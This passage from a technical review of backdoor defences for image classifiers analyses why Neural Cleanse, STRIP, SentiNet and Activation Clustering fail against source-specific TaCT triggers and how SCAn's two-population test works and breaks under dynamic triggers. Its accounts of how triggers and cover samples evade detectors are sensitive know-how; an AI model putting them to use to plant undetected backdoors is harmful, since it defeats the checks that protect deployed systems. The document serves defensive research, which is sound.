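Neural Cleanse does equally poorly at its usual threshold, an anomaly score of 2. It flagged 89 of the 1,376 target classes (6.5%) and 3,096 of the 57,792 clean classes (5.4%), so target classes were only slightly more likely to be flagged.

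A further experiment by Tang and colleagues connects this failure to dominance. They ran Neural Cleanse on five networks whose triggers worked on different shares of all images. The mask for the target class shrank gradually as the share rose. At about 50%, it was smaller than the masks of three-quarters of the clean classes, which is a weak standard for an outlier. A backdoor trained on one source class without cover samples works on close to that share of images, and cover samples push the share far below it.

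SentiNet failed even though Tang and colleagues gave it the exact location of the trigger. When they pasted the trigger onto images of other classes, most predictions did not change, because the network had learned to ignore the trigger in those images. The triggered images fell among the clean ones on both of SentiNet's measures.

The training set contained plenty of poisoned images for Activation Clustering to detect. GTSRB averages about 900 training images per class, so 800 mislabelled images would make up nearly half of a typical target class. Detection was difficult because the triggered images and the clean images of the target class no longer formed separate clusters. The two groups mixed together in a two-dimensional view of the representations, but such a view discards most of the information, and they may still differ in other dimensions.

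The 77.5% may also overstate how badly the full method performs, because Tang and colleagues judged the classes by silhouette score, which Chen, Carvalho and colleagues had already found less reliable than retraining. However, retraining still depends on k-means putting most of the poisoned images in one group, and the mingled representations make that less likely.

As with source-specific triggers, representations separate poorly when the trigger is very subtle, such as a single pixel on CIFAR-10, according to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021). *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) examined triggers that work on unpoisoned networks and found that silhouette scores for sets with and without triggered images overlapped, whether the triggers were universal or limited to certain classes. In contrast,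 *NCCR* found that Activation Clustering scored at least 0.98 on all four attacks it tested, including the three that STRIP had difficulty detecting. How well the method works seems to depend on how each backdoor affects the representations, and universality is only one factor.

Other defences from the same period did no better. Tang and colleagues tested ABS, which looks for individual neurons that a trigger activates strongly. Its false positive rate on CIFAR-10 was 64.3% at a true positive rate of 95%. Tang and colleagues suggest that a source-specific trigger may act through several neurons, together with features of the source class, so that no single neuron stands out. They also tested two methods for removing backdoors. One lowered the attack success rate only from 76% to 74%, and the other from 98% to 92%.

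### Why STRIP does better with fewer classes

Tang and colleagues attribute STRIP's better result on CIFAR-10 to the dataset's smaller number of classes. Suppose cats are the source class and the incoming image is a cat with the trigger. Blending it with another cat leaves only cat features, so the trigger can work and the entropy is low. Blending it with a ship weakens the features that the trigger depends on. If STRIP draws 100 images evenly from all classes, about ten will come from the source class on CIFAR-10, but only two or three on GTSRB, which has 43 classes.

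To test this explanation, they modified STRIP to blend each input only with images from the source class, which a real defender would not know. The false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate fell from 75.4% to 54.2% on GTSRB and from 21.6% to 11.3% on CIFAR-10.

The number of classes therefore explains only part of the difference between the datasets. When every blended image comes from the source class, the number of other classes no longer affects which images are drawn, but the gap fell only from 54 percentage points to 43. The images, the networks' accuracy and the share of cover samples also differed, and any of these could have contributed.

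Knowing the source class did not make STRIP effective, because blending damages the image even when both pictures belong to the same class. Two photographs of one type of sign differ in angle, lighting and position, so laying one over the other blurs the features that the network uses to recognise the sign. A universal trigger works without those features, but a source-specific trigger depends on them, so the prediction becomes less certain and the entropy rises towards that of a clean image.

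The modified test also adds a source of false positives, because a clean image from the source class may keep a stable prediction when blended with other images of that class. On CIFAR-10, about one clean image in ten belongs to the source class, so this could account for much of the 11.3%. On GTSRB, the share would be only about 2% if the classes were equally common, which is far too small to explain the 54.2%.

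### What the designers of STRIP and Neural Cleanse found

Gao and colleagues had already tested STRIP on a source-specific trigger, though they considered such attacks outside the scope of their defence. In CIFAR-10, they used the seven classes from airplane to frog as sources and horse as the target. The trigger worked on 98.2% of images from the source classes, compared with 19.7% of ship images and 12.4% of truck images.

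The entropy distributions of clean and triggered images still differed visibly but now overlapped. This was also a mild version of the problem. With seven source classes out of ten, about 70% of the images drawn for blending would come from classes on which the trigger works, whereas Tang and colleagues used a single source class.

The defender has no triggered examples, so the overlap makes it hard to choose a threshold. With a universal trigger, the gap between the groups is so wide that almost any low threshold works. When the distributions overlap, a small change in the threshold can let many triggered images through. Gao and colleagues therefore concluded that STRIP is ineffective against source-specific triggers and left the problem to future work.

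The STRIP paper also tests an attacker who trains the network to give triggered images high entropy. That attack targets STRIP's measurement directly, while a source-specific trigger removes the property that STRIP measures, even if the attacker doesn't know about STRIP.

Wang and colleagues proposed extending Neural Cleanse to source-specific backdoors. For every pair of source and target classes, the defender looks for a change that moves images from the source to the target, rather than one that moves every image to the target. A source-specific trigger moves images between its own pair of classes, so it no longer has to work on images from every class to be found. In a test on handwritten digits with one poisoned pair, the method detected the backdoor.

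The drawback is computing time, because a network with $N$ classes has $N(N-1)$ pairs to check. For GTSRB, that means 1,806 pairs instead of 43 classes. Wang and colleagues needed 14.6 seconds per class for the face-recognition network with 1,283 people, or 5.2 hours in total. If each pair took as long, checking all 1.6 million pairs would take about 278 days on the same hardware. They suggest that a divide-and-conquer search could reduce the extra computation from a factor of $N$ to a factor of $\log N$, but leave a detailed evaluation to later work.

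Tang and colleagues dispute that a divide-and-conquer search would save time. Such a search tests several source classes together and looks more closely at any group that seems suspicious. This works only if the backdoor can still be detected when it doesn't affect most classes in the group, and Neural Cleanse flagged just 6.5% of the target classes when it tested all source classes together. Smaller groups might reveal more, but the search has to start with large ones to save time.

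Searching by pairs may also produce more false positives on realistic data. Some classes are naturally similar, such as speed-limit signs that differ in one digit, and a small change can make even a model without a backdoor classify one as the other. The test on handwritten digits had only ten classes and one poisoned pair, too few to show how often this would happen.

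## Testing whether one class contains two populations

The statistical contamination analyzer (SCAn) tests each class once, which means 43 tests on GTSRB, whereas looking for a backdoor between every pair of classes takes 1,806 searches. SCAn can find source-specific triggers as well as universal ones. Tang and colleagues introduced it together with TaCT in 2019 and published it at the USENIX Security conference in 2021.

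SCAn looks for classes that contain two populations. An attacker creates such a class by giving triggered images from other classes the target label, which mixes them with the target class's genuine members. Under TaCT, the two groups overlap so much that clustering the class does not separate them. But poisoning one class has little effect on how images vary within the others. A defender can therefore use all the classes to learn how images of one kind normally vary, and then check whether any class looks more like a mixture of two kinds.

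### Why clustering needs an outside scale

Suppose a representation has two activations. The first responds to lighting and has a standard deviation of 10 within every class, while the second has a standard deviation of 1. Half of the images in the target class carry a trigger, which raises the second activation by 4 and leaves the first unchanged.

Activation Clustering uses k-means, which looks for the split that most reduces the squared distances between images and the centres of their groups. Separating bright images from dark ones reduces the average squared distance by about 64, while separating triggered images from genuine ones reduces it by only 4, so k-means splits the class by lighting.

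Dividing each activation by its usual standard deviation reverses the result. The lighting split now reduces the average squared distance by 0.64 and the trigger split still reduces it by 4, so the same algorithm finds the triggered images.

The usual standard deviation has to come from outside the infected class, because the trigger raises the variance of the second activation within that class from 1 to 5. Dividing by the larger variance would shrink the squared distance between the two groups from 16 to 3.2, because part of the gap would count as normal variation.

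Tang and colleagues also applied three standard outlier-detection methods, including k-means, directly to a TaCT-infected network's representations of the target class. All three produced many false positives.

### Identity and variation

SCAn treats each representation as the sum of two parts:

$$r = \mu_t + \varepsilon$$

The identity $\mu_t$ is the same for every image in class $t$, and the variation $\varepsilon$ differs from image to image. The idea comes from face recognition, where the identity reflects a person's features and the variation reflects pose, lighting and expression. A smile changes a face in a similar way whoever is smiling, so SCAn assumes that $\varepsilon$ has the same distribution in every class. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, a 2020 review, describes SCAn as specific to image classification tasks in which this assumption holds.

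An infected class has two identities, $\mu_1$ for the genuine images and $\mu_2$ for the triggered ones:

$$r = \mu_1 + \varepsilon \quad \text{or} \quad r = \mu_2 + \varepsilon$$

The defender needs two covariance matrices to use this model. $S_\mu$ describes how identities differ between classes, and $S_\varepsilon$ describes how images vary within a class. The defender can compute $r$ for each clean image but cannot observe its two parts, so SCAn estimates the matrices with an expectation-maximisation algorithm. The algorithm starts with a guess at both matrices and uses them to work out the most likely identity of each class and the variation of each image. It then recomputes the matrices from those values and repeats the two steps.

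For a class of $m$ images with average representation $\bar r$, the published formula for the identity simplifies to

$$\mu = S_\mu \left(S_\mu + \tfrac{1}{m} S_\varepsilon\right)^{-1} \bar r$$

The estimate of a class's identity is the class average pulled towards zero, which the model assumes is the average identity of all classes. With a single activation and both variances equal to 1, the average of $m$ images is multiplied by $m/(m+1)$. This factor is 0.999 for 900 images, about the size of an average GTSRB class, but 0.86 for six images. The correction therefore matters mainly for face datasets with a few photographs of each person, where an average of six images is a noisy estimate.

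### Splitting a class into two groups

With $S_\varepsilon$ fixed, SCAn turns to the data under suspicion and divides every class in two:

1. Assign each image in the class to one of two groups at random.
2. Estimate the identities $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ of the groups.
3. Compute the direction $v = S_\varepsilon^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_2)$.
4. Project each representation onto $v$ and reassign the image according to which side of the midpoint between the two identities it falls on.
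5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the split stops changing.

The direction $v$ is a linear discriminant, which means it maximizes the ratio of the squared distance between the projected identities to the variance within the groups. It can differ from the line that joins the two identities. Suppose two activations each have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.8, and the trigger raises only the first, by 1. Then $v$ points along (1, −0.8). The trigger doesn't affect the second activation, but the second predicts much of the normal variation in the first, so subtracting 0.8 times the second removes that variation and leaves the trigger's effect. The ratio is about 2.8 along $v$, compared with 1 along the line that joins the identities.

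Step 4 puts each image in the group whose identity is nearer in Mahalanobis distance. (The published rule has the inequality reversed, which swaps the group names in each round but gives the same split.) The procedure is therefore close to k-means with distances measured by $S_\varepsilon$. SCAn's main additions to Activation Clustering are the scale, which comes from clean images of all classes, and the test that follows the split.

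### The statistic J and what makes it large

The algorithm splits clean classes too, so SCAn has to measure how much better two groups fit than one. It compares a single normal distribution with mean $\mu_t$ against two with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, all with covariance $S_\varepsilon$. The statistic $J$ is twice the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

$$J_t = \sum_{i} \left[ (r_i-\mu_t)^T S_\varepsilon^{-1}(r_i-\mu_t) - (r_i-\mu_{g_i})^T S_\varepsilon^{-1}(r_i-\mu_{g_i}) \right]$$

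Here $g_i$ is the group, 1 or 2, to which the algorithm assigned image $i$. The first term is the image's squared Mahalanobis distance from the class mean, and the second is its squared distance from its group's mean.

Ma and colleagues showed that $J$ has a simple form when the groups are correctly separated. Let the class contain $n_1$ genuine and $n_2$ triggered images, $N$ in total, and write $D^2$ for the squared Mahalanobis distance between the group means:

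$$D^2 = (\mu_1-\mu_2)^T S_\varepsilon^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_2)$$

The mean of the whole class is the weighted average of the group means, $\mu_t = (n_1\mu_1 + n_2\mu_2)/N$. The group means therefore lie at these distances from it:

$$\mu_1 - \mu_t = \frac{n_2}{N}(\mu_1-\mu_2) \qquad\qquad \mu_2 - \mu_t = -\frac{n_1}{N}(\mu_1-\mu_2)$$

Within a group, the deviations from the group's own mean add up to zero. Measuring from the class mean instead thus adds the same amount for each image on average, namely the squared distance between the two means. This is $(n_2/N)^2D^2$ for each genuine image and $(n_1/N)^2D^2$ for each triggered one. Adding over all the images gives

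$$J = n_1\left(\frac{n_2}{N}\right)^2 D^2 + n_2\left(\frac{n_1}{N}\right)^2 D^2 = \frac{n_1 n_2 (n_1+n_2)}{N^2}\,D^2 = \frac{n_1 n_2}{N}\,D^2$$

The result is exact for ordinary averages and approximate for SCAn's slightly adjusted identities. In the earlier example with values 1, 3, 7 and 9, $D^2$ is 36 and $n_1n_2/N$ is 1, so the formula again gives 36.

Take a class of 1,000 images with a squared distance of 4 between the groups. Fifty triggered images give

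$$J = \frac{950 \times 50}{1000} \times 4 = 190$$

With five triggered images, $J$ is $995 \times 5/1000 \times 4$, or about 20. When triggered images are rare, each one adds about $D^2$ to $J$, regardless of class size. $J$ grows more slowly as their share rises, and for a class of fixed size it reaches its maximum, 1,000 in this example, when half the images are triggered.

Neither 190 nor 20 would be enough to identify this class as infected, because clean classes also have a positive $J$. Cutting a normal distribution at its mean produces two halves whose means are about 1.6 standard deviations apart, a squared distance of 2.55. For 1,000 clean images, this meaningless cut gives $J = 250 \times 2.55$, or about 637. The algorithm would tend to converge on such a cut in the infected class as well, since it fits better than the true division into 950 genuine and 50 triggered images. For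 the true division to score higher, $D^2$ would have to exceed about 13. With hundreds of activations, chance patterns in the data raise this threshold further.

### Comparing J across classes

No fixed value of $J$ marks a class as infected, so SCAn compares each class with the others, using the median absolute deviation (MAD):

$$J_t^* = \frac{\left| J_t - \mathrm{median}(J) \right|}{1.4826 \times \mathrm{MAD}(J)}$$

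The test flags class $t$ as infected if $J_t^*$ exceeds $e^2$, about 7.39. As written, the formula would also flag an unusually low $J$, although Tang and colleagues say they aim to find high values.

They derive this formula using Wilks's theorem, under which twice a log-likelihood ratio approximately follows a chi-squared distribution when the simpler explanation is true. The number of degrees of freedom, $k$, may be in the tens of thousands here, so they treat the distribution as normal and standardise $J$ by subtracting $k$ and dividing by $\sqrt{2k}$. The defender never needs to know $k$, because applying the same shift and scale to every class does not change $J^*$. The theorem does not cover a split that the algorithm has chosen to fit the data, but the comparison across classes also compensates for this weakness.

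The threshold of $e^2$ is much stricter than Neural Cleanse's threshold of 2. If scores for clean classes were normally distributed, a threshold of 2 would flag about 4.6% of them, or roughly two of the 42 clean classes in an infected GTSRB network. Tang and colleagues, also assuming a normal distribution, put the chance of a false alarm with $e^2$ below one in a billion.

Suppose the clean classes have a median $J$ of 700 with a median absolute deviation of 40. The test would then flag a class if its $J$ exceeded about 1,138. With 50 triggered images among 1,000, reaching that threshold takes a squared distance of about 24, but with 500 it takes only 4.6. An attacker who adds fewer images can therefore use a trigger that changes the representation more without being flagged.

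### Checking images as they arrive

SCAn can also run while the model is in use. The defender first estimates the covariances and splits each class using only clean images. When a new image arrives, SCAn adds it to the class the network predicts, repeats the split for that class and recalculates $J^*$. It flags the image if $J^*$ exceeds the threshold and the image falls in the group with fewer clean images.

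The defence flags a new image only if its class now seems to contain two populations and the image belongs to the suspicious one. A clean image can therefore pass even after an attack has begun, as long as it falls in the same group as most of the clean images.

One triggered image barely changes $J$, so the run-time version cannot detect the first triggered images to arrive. Tang and colleagues estimate that it needs about 50 before it detects further ones reliably. STRIP and SentiNet test each image separately, so they do not have this delay.

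### Results on universal and source-specific triggers

Tang and colleagues tested SCAn in the same way as the older detectors. Offline, they used 1,376 GTSRB networks for each kind of trigger, and at run time they used 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images per dataset. On CIFAR-10, they trained 320 networks of each kind. The training data for each CIFAR-10 network with TaCT included 1,000 mislabelled images and 1,500 cover samples from three classes. SCAn estimated its covariances from 1,000 clean test images.

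The table gives SCAn's false positive rates at three true positive rates, again counting classes offline and images at run time.

| Test | 95% detected | 99% detected | 99.5% detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, offline, universal | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GTSRB, offline, TaCT | 0.15% | 0.15% | 0.19% |
| GTSRB, run time, universal | 0.20% | 0.55% | 0.74% |
| GTSRB, run time, TaCT | 0.32% | 1.10% | 1.82% |
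| CIFAR-10, offline, universal | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, offline, TaCT | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, run time, universal | 0.19% | 0.21% | 0.34% |
| CIFAR-10, run time, TaCT | 0.47% | 0.48% | 0.75% |

Against TaCT, the four older detectors had false positive rates between 21% and 95% at the lowest of these detection targets. Offline, SCAn wrongly flagged 0.15% of clean classes on GTSRB, or about 87 of 57,792, which is roughly one for every 16 networks. On CIFAR-10, it flagged none of the 2,880 clean classes.

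These rates measure how well $J^*$ ranks infected classes above clean ones. They do not measure how often the fixed threshold of $e^2$ succeeds, because each rate comes from whatever threshold catches the stated share of attacks.

The run-time version did slightly worse, which Tang and colleagues attribute to its need to accumulate triggered images. Missing the first 50 of 2,000 triggered images would lower the true positive rate by 2.5 percentage points, so a rate of 95% would still be possible. A rate of 99.5% allows only ten misses, so SCAn has to start flagging images on weaker evidence, and the false positive rate on GTSRB rises to 1.82%. Testing with 2,000 triggered images also favors the method, since it might never detect an attacker who uses the trigger ten times.

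Averaging over all clean images may hide a high error rate in the target class. The rate of 0.32% on GTSRB is about six of the 2,000 clean images. SCAn flags an image only if its class has a high $J^*$, so most of the six probably came from the target class. If the test images were spread evenly over the 43 classes, about 47 of the clean ones belonged to that class, and six would be more than a tenth of them.

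### Larger datasets and other triggers

Tang and colleagues also tested SCAn on ILSVRC2012, the 1,000-class version of ImageNet, and on MegaFace, a face dataset with about 4 million training images of 647,608 people. On each of these datasets, and on GTSRB, they trained one clean network and four networks with TaCT, each with a different trigger. They used larger networks, ResNet50 and ResNet101, for the two big datasets. Mislabelled images made up 2% of the training data and cover samples 1%, and they gave SCAn a tenth of each dataset as clean data.

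Three of the four backdoor triggers had success rates of at least 96.5% on every dataset, and the fourth had rates between 81% and 84%. The infected networks' accuracy on clean images stayed within about half a percentage point of the clean network's. In every infected network, $J^*$ was orders of magnitude higher for the target class than for the other classes.

These attacks were very large, however. Two per cent of the dataset is about 25,600 images for ILSVRC2012, where an average class has 1,280, and about 80,000 for MegaFace, where an average person has six. If one target class received them all, as the description suggests, a defender could have identified it by counting the images in each class. The tests show that SCAn can handle big networks and hundreds of thousands of classes, but they provide little evidence of how well it detects smaller attacks.

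$J^*$ measures whether a class has two parts, so it can also rise without an attack. In MegaFace, classes for people with both baby and adult photographs had a higher $J^*$ than other clean classes, though still well below the infected ones.

On GTSRB, Tang and colleagues varied the size and position of a box-shaped trigger. Small triggers in the centre of the image mixed the representations most thoroughly, but SCAn still detected a 2-by-2-pixel box there. It also detected a faint picture of Hello Kitty blended into the whole image.

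In another test, they used a poisoning method called Poison Frogs, which makes an image look like one class while its representation resembles another. They added 70 such images to the dog class of a network that distinguishes dogs from fish, and $J$ for the dogs rose far above $J$ for the fish. They compared $J$ directly because, with only two classes, both values are equally far from the median, so $J^*$ is the same for both.

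### What other researchers found

Ma and colleagues reimplemented SCAn and tested it on universal triggers with a larger network, an 18-layer ResNet. Offline, it identified the target class in 165 of 172 infected GTSRB networks and 37 of 40 CIFAR-10 networks. It wrongly flagged 6 of 7,224 clean classes on GTSRB and 4 of 360 on CIFAR-10. These results broadly agree with the original ones.

The run-time version did noticeably worse than in the original tests. It detected 88% of triggered images on GTSRB and 91% on CIFAR-10, and the published precision implies false positive rates of about 4.5% and 3.6%. STRIP and SentiNet performed about as well on the same triggers, so any advantage SCAn has at run time is limited to triggers that do not work on every class.

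The results for TaCT are much less consistent. In *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) used SCAn to remove poisoned examples from the training data of an 18-layer ResNet. They tried to poison as few examples as each attack needed. On GTSRB, SCAn removed all the images that TaCT had mislabelled, along with 2.6% of the clean ones. Retraining on the remaining data reduced the attack success rate from 99.8% to 0.1%. On CIFAR-10, SCAn found none of the mislabelled images in any of three runs, and the attack success rate after retraining was still 98.0%.

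Activation Clustering showed the same pattern, finding 99.5% of the mislabelled images on GTSRB and none on CIFAR-10. SPECTRE, another detector that looks for anomalies in representations, found 0% on GTSRB and 100% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 representations therefore contained traces of TaCT that SCAn's test missed.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with the same proportions as Tang and colleagues, 2% mislabelled images and 3% cover samples. SCAn failed to identify the target class. It also failed against TaCT on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which have 100 and 200 classes. SCAn usually did well against universal triggers. It found more than 95% of poisoned images on those two datasets, with almost no false positives, but on CIFAR-10 it missed the simple patch trigger from *BadNets*.

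A shortage of triggered images cannot explain the failure on CIFAR-10. The target class had 1,000 of them and 5,000 genuine images, so $J$ for a correct split would be 833 times the squared distance between the groups. Two other things had changed since the original experiment: the network was an 18-layer ResNet instead of a small eight-layer one, and SCAn estimated the covariances from 300 clean images instead of 1,000.

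Detectors still test each class for two groups. Qi and colleagues' detector uses a similar mixture model to find the target class. Yang and colleagues' detector, SCR, replaces the shared variation with a separate baseline for each image. It reconstructs the image's representation as a weighted average of those of clean images from the same class, then subtracts this baseline. It then fits two groups to what remains in each class, one centred on zero and one shifted away from it, and uses the median absolute deviation to find classes with an unusually large shift. Its threshold of 10 corresponds to about 6.7 on SCAn's scale. SCR found at least 99.8% of the images that TaCT had mislabelled on all three datasets, with false positive rates of 5.9% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on the other two.

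Yang and colleagues also tested SCR without the comparison between classes, letting it flag images in every class. The average false positive rate over all attacks rose from 2.0% to 47.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 0.2% to 63.0% on Tiny ImageNet, while the true positive rate hardly changed.

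## The assumptions of the two-population test and how dynamic triggers break them

SCAn assumes that the defender has clean data, that the attacker has used enough triggered images, and that most classes contain no triggered images. It also assumes that images vary in the same way within every class, and that triggered images differ on average from the genuine images of the target class. Dynamic triggers mainly threaten these last two assumptions.

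### How much clean data SCAn needs

Tang and colleagues usually gave SCAn a tenth of the dataset as clean images, but in a test with 2% mislabelled images and 1% cover samples, 0.3% was still enough to distinguish the target class. On GTSRB, 0.3% would be about 118 images, fewer than three per class. Their GTSRB network represents each image with 512 activations, and a 512-by-512 covariance matrix computed from 118 images has no inverse, so a defender would have to adjust the matrix before using it.

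A rough estimate may be enough when the attack is large. In these tests, about 800 triggered images joined a class that averages 900.

Tang and colleagues also put triggered images into the supposedly clean set. SCAn still worked when they made up 17% of each class. Such images make the trigger's effect look like normal variation. Suppose a share $p$ of every class carries a trigger that moves the representation by the same amount each time. The squared distance between genuine and triggered images then appears to be

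$$D^2_{\text{measured}} = \frac{D^2}{1 + p(1-p)D^2}$$

This value can't exceed $1/(p(1-p))$ however strong the trigger is, and that limit is about 7.1 when $p$ is 17%. In the earlier example of a class of 1,000 images, SCAn needed a squared distance of 4.6 to detect 500 triggered images and about 24 to detect 50. It could therefore still detect the larger attack, but it would miss the smaller one once contamination passed about 4%. The 17% figure probably applies only to large attacks.

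### How many triggered images SCAn needs

The estimate of about 50 triggered images for reliable run-time detection fits the formula $J = (n_1n_2/N)\,D^2$. If 1,000 clean images are spread evenly over the 43 classes of GTSRB, the target class has about 23. $J$ is then $7.0\,D^2$ with 10 triggered images and $15.8\,D^2$ with 50. Further triggered images add little, because $J$ stays below $23\,D^2$ unless the class gains more clean images.

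Ma and colleagues call this delay a severe drawback, since an attacker could pass an authentication system dozens of times before SCAn reacts.

The number of triggered images matters offline too. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) describes a version of SCAn modified to search a training set. This version made no errors on two benchmarks with hundreds of poisoned examples, and its other results were consistent with needing a minimum of about 50.

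### How many classes can be infected

SCAn compares each class with the median class, so it should tolerate infections in just under half of them. In practice the limit can be much lower. When Tang and colleagues gave each target class its own trigger and used 1% of the data as the clean set, SCAn began to miss infected classes once eight of the 43 classes in GTSRB (19%) were infected.

One reason is that the infected classes raise both the median and the median absolute deviation. Suppose $J$ is normally distributed among clean classes and much higher in infected ones. The threshold then lies about 7.6 standard deviations above the clean-class mean if one of 43 classes is infected, about 10 above if eight are, and about 44 above if 21 are. In the last case, SCAn can detect infected classes only if the trigger separates the two groups very clearly.

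More clean data helps, probably because a better estimate of normal variation makes $J$ more consistent across clean classes. On GTSRB, Tang and colleagues found that SCAn could handle 21 target classes when it had clean data equal to 18% of the dataset, or about 7,000 images.

An attacker can defeat the comparison by infecting more than half the classes, but on ILSVRC2012 this lowered accuracy on clean images from 76.3% to 71.1% and the attack success rate from 99.3% to 58.4%. An all-to-all attack infects every class, so there is no clean majority to compare with.

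### Why the chi-squared theory does not apply

Tang and colleagues justify their threshold with Wilks's theorem, but the theorem requires regularity conditions that tests for a mixture of two groups violate. Shi and Drton (2024) review this problem, which statisticians had noticed by 1971, in *On universal inference in Gaussian mixture models*.

A two-group model can describe a single group in more than one way. The second group's share can be zero, in which case its mean can have any value, or the two means can be equal, in which case the shares can have any value. The data therefore cannot determine these parameters. *Model Selection for Mixture Models* (2018) adds that the redundant group lies at the edge of the range of possible models. Both facts invalidate the usual derivation.

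Shi and Drton study a simple case in which one group has mean 0, the other has an unknown mean and both have variance 1. When there is really only one group, the likelihood ratio statistic grows without limit as the sample grows, at the rate of $\log\log n$, instead of settling into a chi-squared distribution. The growth is very slow, with $\log\log n$ rising only from 1.9 for a thousand values to 2.6 for a million.

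SCAn's statistic departs much further from the theory. An ordinary mixture test leaves each image's group uncertain, whereas SCAn assigns every image to the group that fits it better. For 1,000 clean values of one activation, this assignment gives a $J$ of about 637. For the ordinary test, Shi and Drton cite simulations in which samples of under 1,000 gave values close to a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, whose mean is 2. SCAn's $J$ also grows in proportion to the number of images, so neither the chi-squared distribution nor the $\log\log n$ result describes it.

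Comparing classes avoids the need for a theoretical distribution, because the other classes show what $J$ looks like without an attack. But this works only if clean classes have similar values of $J$. A clean class with 2,000 images has about twice the $J$ of one with 1,000, so the comparison is less reliable when class sizes differ greatly.

The comparison also cannot support the claim that a false alarm has a probability below one in a billion. That figure depends on $J$ being normally distributed far into the tail, and 10 or 43 classes are too few to check this. In Ma and colleagues' tests with universal triggers, SCAn raised false alarms far more often than that.

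Statisticians have ways to set a valid threshold. *Likelihood Asymptotics in Nonregular Settings* (2022) describes the parametric bootstrap, which simulates many one-group datasets and computes the likelihood ratio for each. Shi and Drton analyse a test that fits the two-group model to one part of the data and computes the likelihood ratio on the rest. For a false positive rate of at most 1%, the threshold is $-2\log 0.01$, or about 9.2, whatever the sample size. They prove that this test can detect a faint second group at the same rate as the ordinary likelihood ratio test. Both methods need a model that correctly describes how clean images vary.

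### Whether variation is normal and shared

SCAn assumes that variation within a class follows a normal distribution and that this distribution is the same for every class. Tang and colleagues take SCAn's success as evidence that the normal distribution describes representations well.

Ma and colleagues used the Shapiro-Wilk test to check whether the features were normally distributed. Under a dynamic attack, about 60% of the features failed the test at the 95% confidence level. If all the features had been normal, about 5% would have failed.

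This result shows that the assumption is false, but the violation may not matter much. With enough data, the test rejects normality even when the departure from it is small. The networks in these experiments also use non-negative activations, so some departure is likely under any trigger, and SCAn did well on universal triggers despite it.

The shape of the distribution may have little effect on $J$. Splitting 1,000 clean values with variance 1 at the best point gives a $J$ of about 637 if the values are normal, 647 if they follow the strongly skewed exponential distribution, and 750 if they are spread evenly over an interval. If all classes have the same shape, even these differences cancel when the classes are compared.

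Differences between classes are more harmful. A clean class whose variance is 2 instead of 1 gets a $J$ of about 1,274, double the usual value. In the earlier example, SCAn flagged classes above 1,138, so it would wrongly flag this one. The raised scores for people with both baby and adult photographs in MegaFace are a mild case of this problem.

### What happens when the means are equal

A universal trigger tends to change every representation in a similar way, which moves the average. A dynamic trigger can change each one differently. The representation of a triggered image is then

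$$r = \mu_2 + \varepsilon + \delta$$

where $\delta$ is the part of the trigger's effect that differs between images and averages to zero. $J$ measures the distance between $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$. The variation in $\delta$ adds to the spread of the triggered group, so the two groups no longer have the same covariance.

Suppose an activation has variance 1 and a trigger always raises it by 4. The squared distance between the means of the clean and triggered groups is then 16. If the trigger instead raises the activation by 4 in three-quarters of the images and lowers it by 4 in the rest, the average shift is only 2, so the squared distance falls to 4, and the triggered group's variance rises to 13. If increases and decreases are equally common, the two means are the same and the triggered group's variance is 17.

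The network's last layer does not prevent this. It has to give the target label the highest score for every triggered image, so these images must have something in common. But genuine images of the target class also get their highest score for that label, so what the triggered images share need not distinguish them from genuine ones.

Consider a class with 500 genuine images and 500 triggered ones. One activation has mean 0 in both groups, with variance 1 for the genuine images and 4 for the triggered ones. For the true division, the formula gives

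$$J = \frac{500 \times 500}{1000} \times \frac{(0-0)^2}{1} = 0$$

A test based on means cannot distinguish the groups, although they are quite different. Only 0.27% of the genuine images have values above 3 or below −3, compared with 13.4% of the triggered ones.

SCAn isn't given the true division, so it would cut the class at zero. The wider spread raises $J$ for this cut to about 1,430, compared with 637 for a clean class. SCAn might flag the class, but each side of the cut would contain about half the triggered images, so the cut would not separate them from the genuine ones. If the variances were the other way round, 4 for genuine images and 1 for triggered ones, $J$ would be only about 360 and the infected class would look less suspicious than a clean one.

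Ma and colleagues argue that real dynamic triggers come close to this case. In a two-dimensional view of a CIFAR-10 network's representations, genuine and triggered images were thoroughly mixed under a dynamic trigger but not under a universal one. This view cannot show that the means are equal in all the other dimensions. Ma and colleagues conclude that a detector should also examine how activations vary together, as their method, Beatrix, does.

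### SCAn's scores on dynamic triggers

Ma and colleagues tested SCAn on the input-aware attack, in which the attacker controls training and teaches the network to ignore a trigger made for another image. They report F1 scores, which combine two rates. Recall is the true positive rate, and precision is the share of flagged items that are really infected or triggered:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

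The last column below follows from the published precision and the size of each test.

| Test | F1, universal | F1, dynamic | True positive rate, dynamic | False positive rate, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, offline | 96.2% | 36.9% | 44.2% | 2.3% |
| CIFAR-10, offline | 91.4% | 47.1% | 40.0% | 3.3% |
| GTSRB, run time | 91.4% | 75.3% | 83.3% | 38% |
| CIFAR-10, run time | 93.5% | 33.0% | 28.6% | 45% |

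The drop is uneven. Offline, SCAn lost more on GTSRB, while at run time it lost 16 percentage points there and 60 on CIFAR-10.

The offline difference between GTSRB and CIFAR-10 means little. Ma and colleagues trained one dynamic network for each target class, 43 on GTSRB and ten on CIFAR-10. SCAn found similar shares of the target classes, 19 of 43 and four of ten. It also wrongly flagged 41 of 1,806 clean classes on GTSRB and three of 90 on CIFAR-10. The false positive rate was slightly lower on GTSRB, but false alarms reduce precision much more there because each network has 42 clean classes instead of nine.

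The run-time difference is real, but the 75.3% figure overstates how well SCAn performs. Half of the 4,000 test images carried a trigger, so a detector that flagged every image would have a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 score of 66.7%. On GTSRB, SCAn caught most of the triggered images but also flagged about 760 of the 2,000 clean ones. On CIFAR-10, it flagged a larger share of clean images than of triggered ones.

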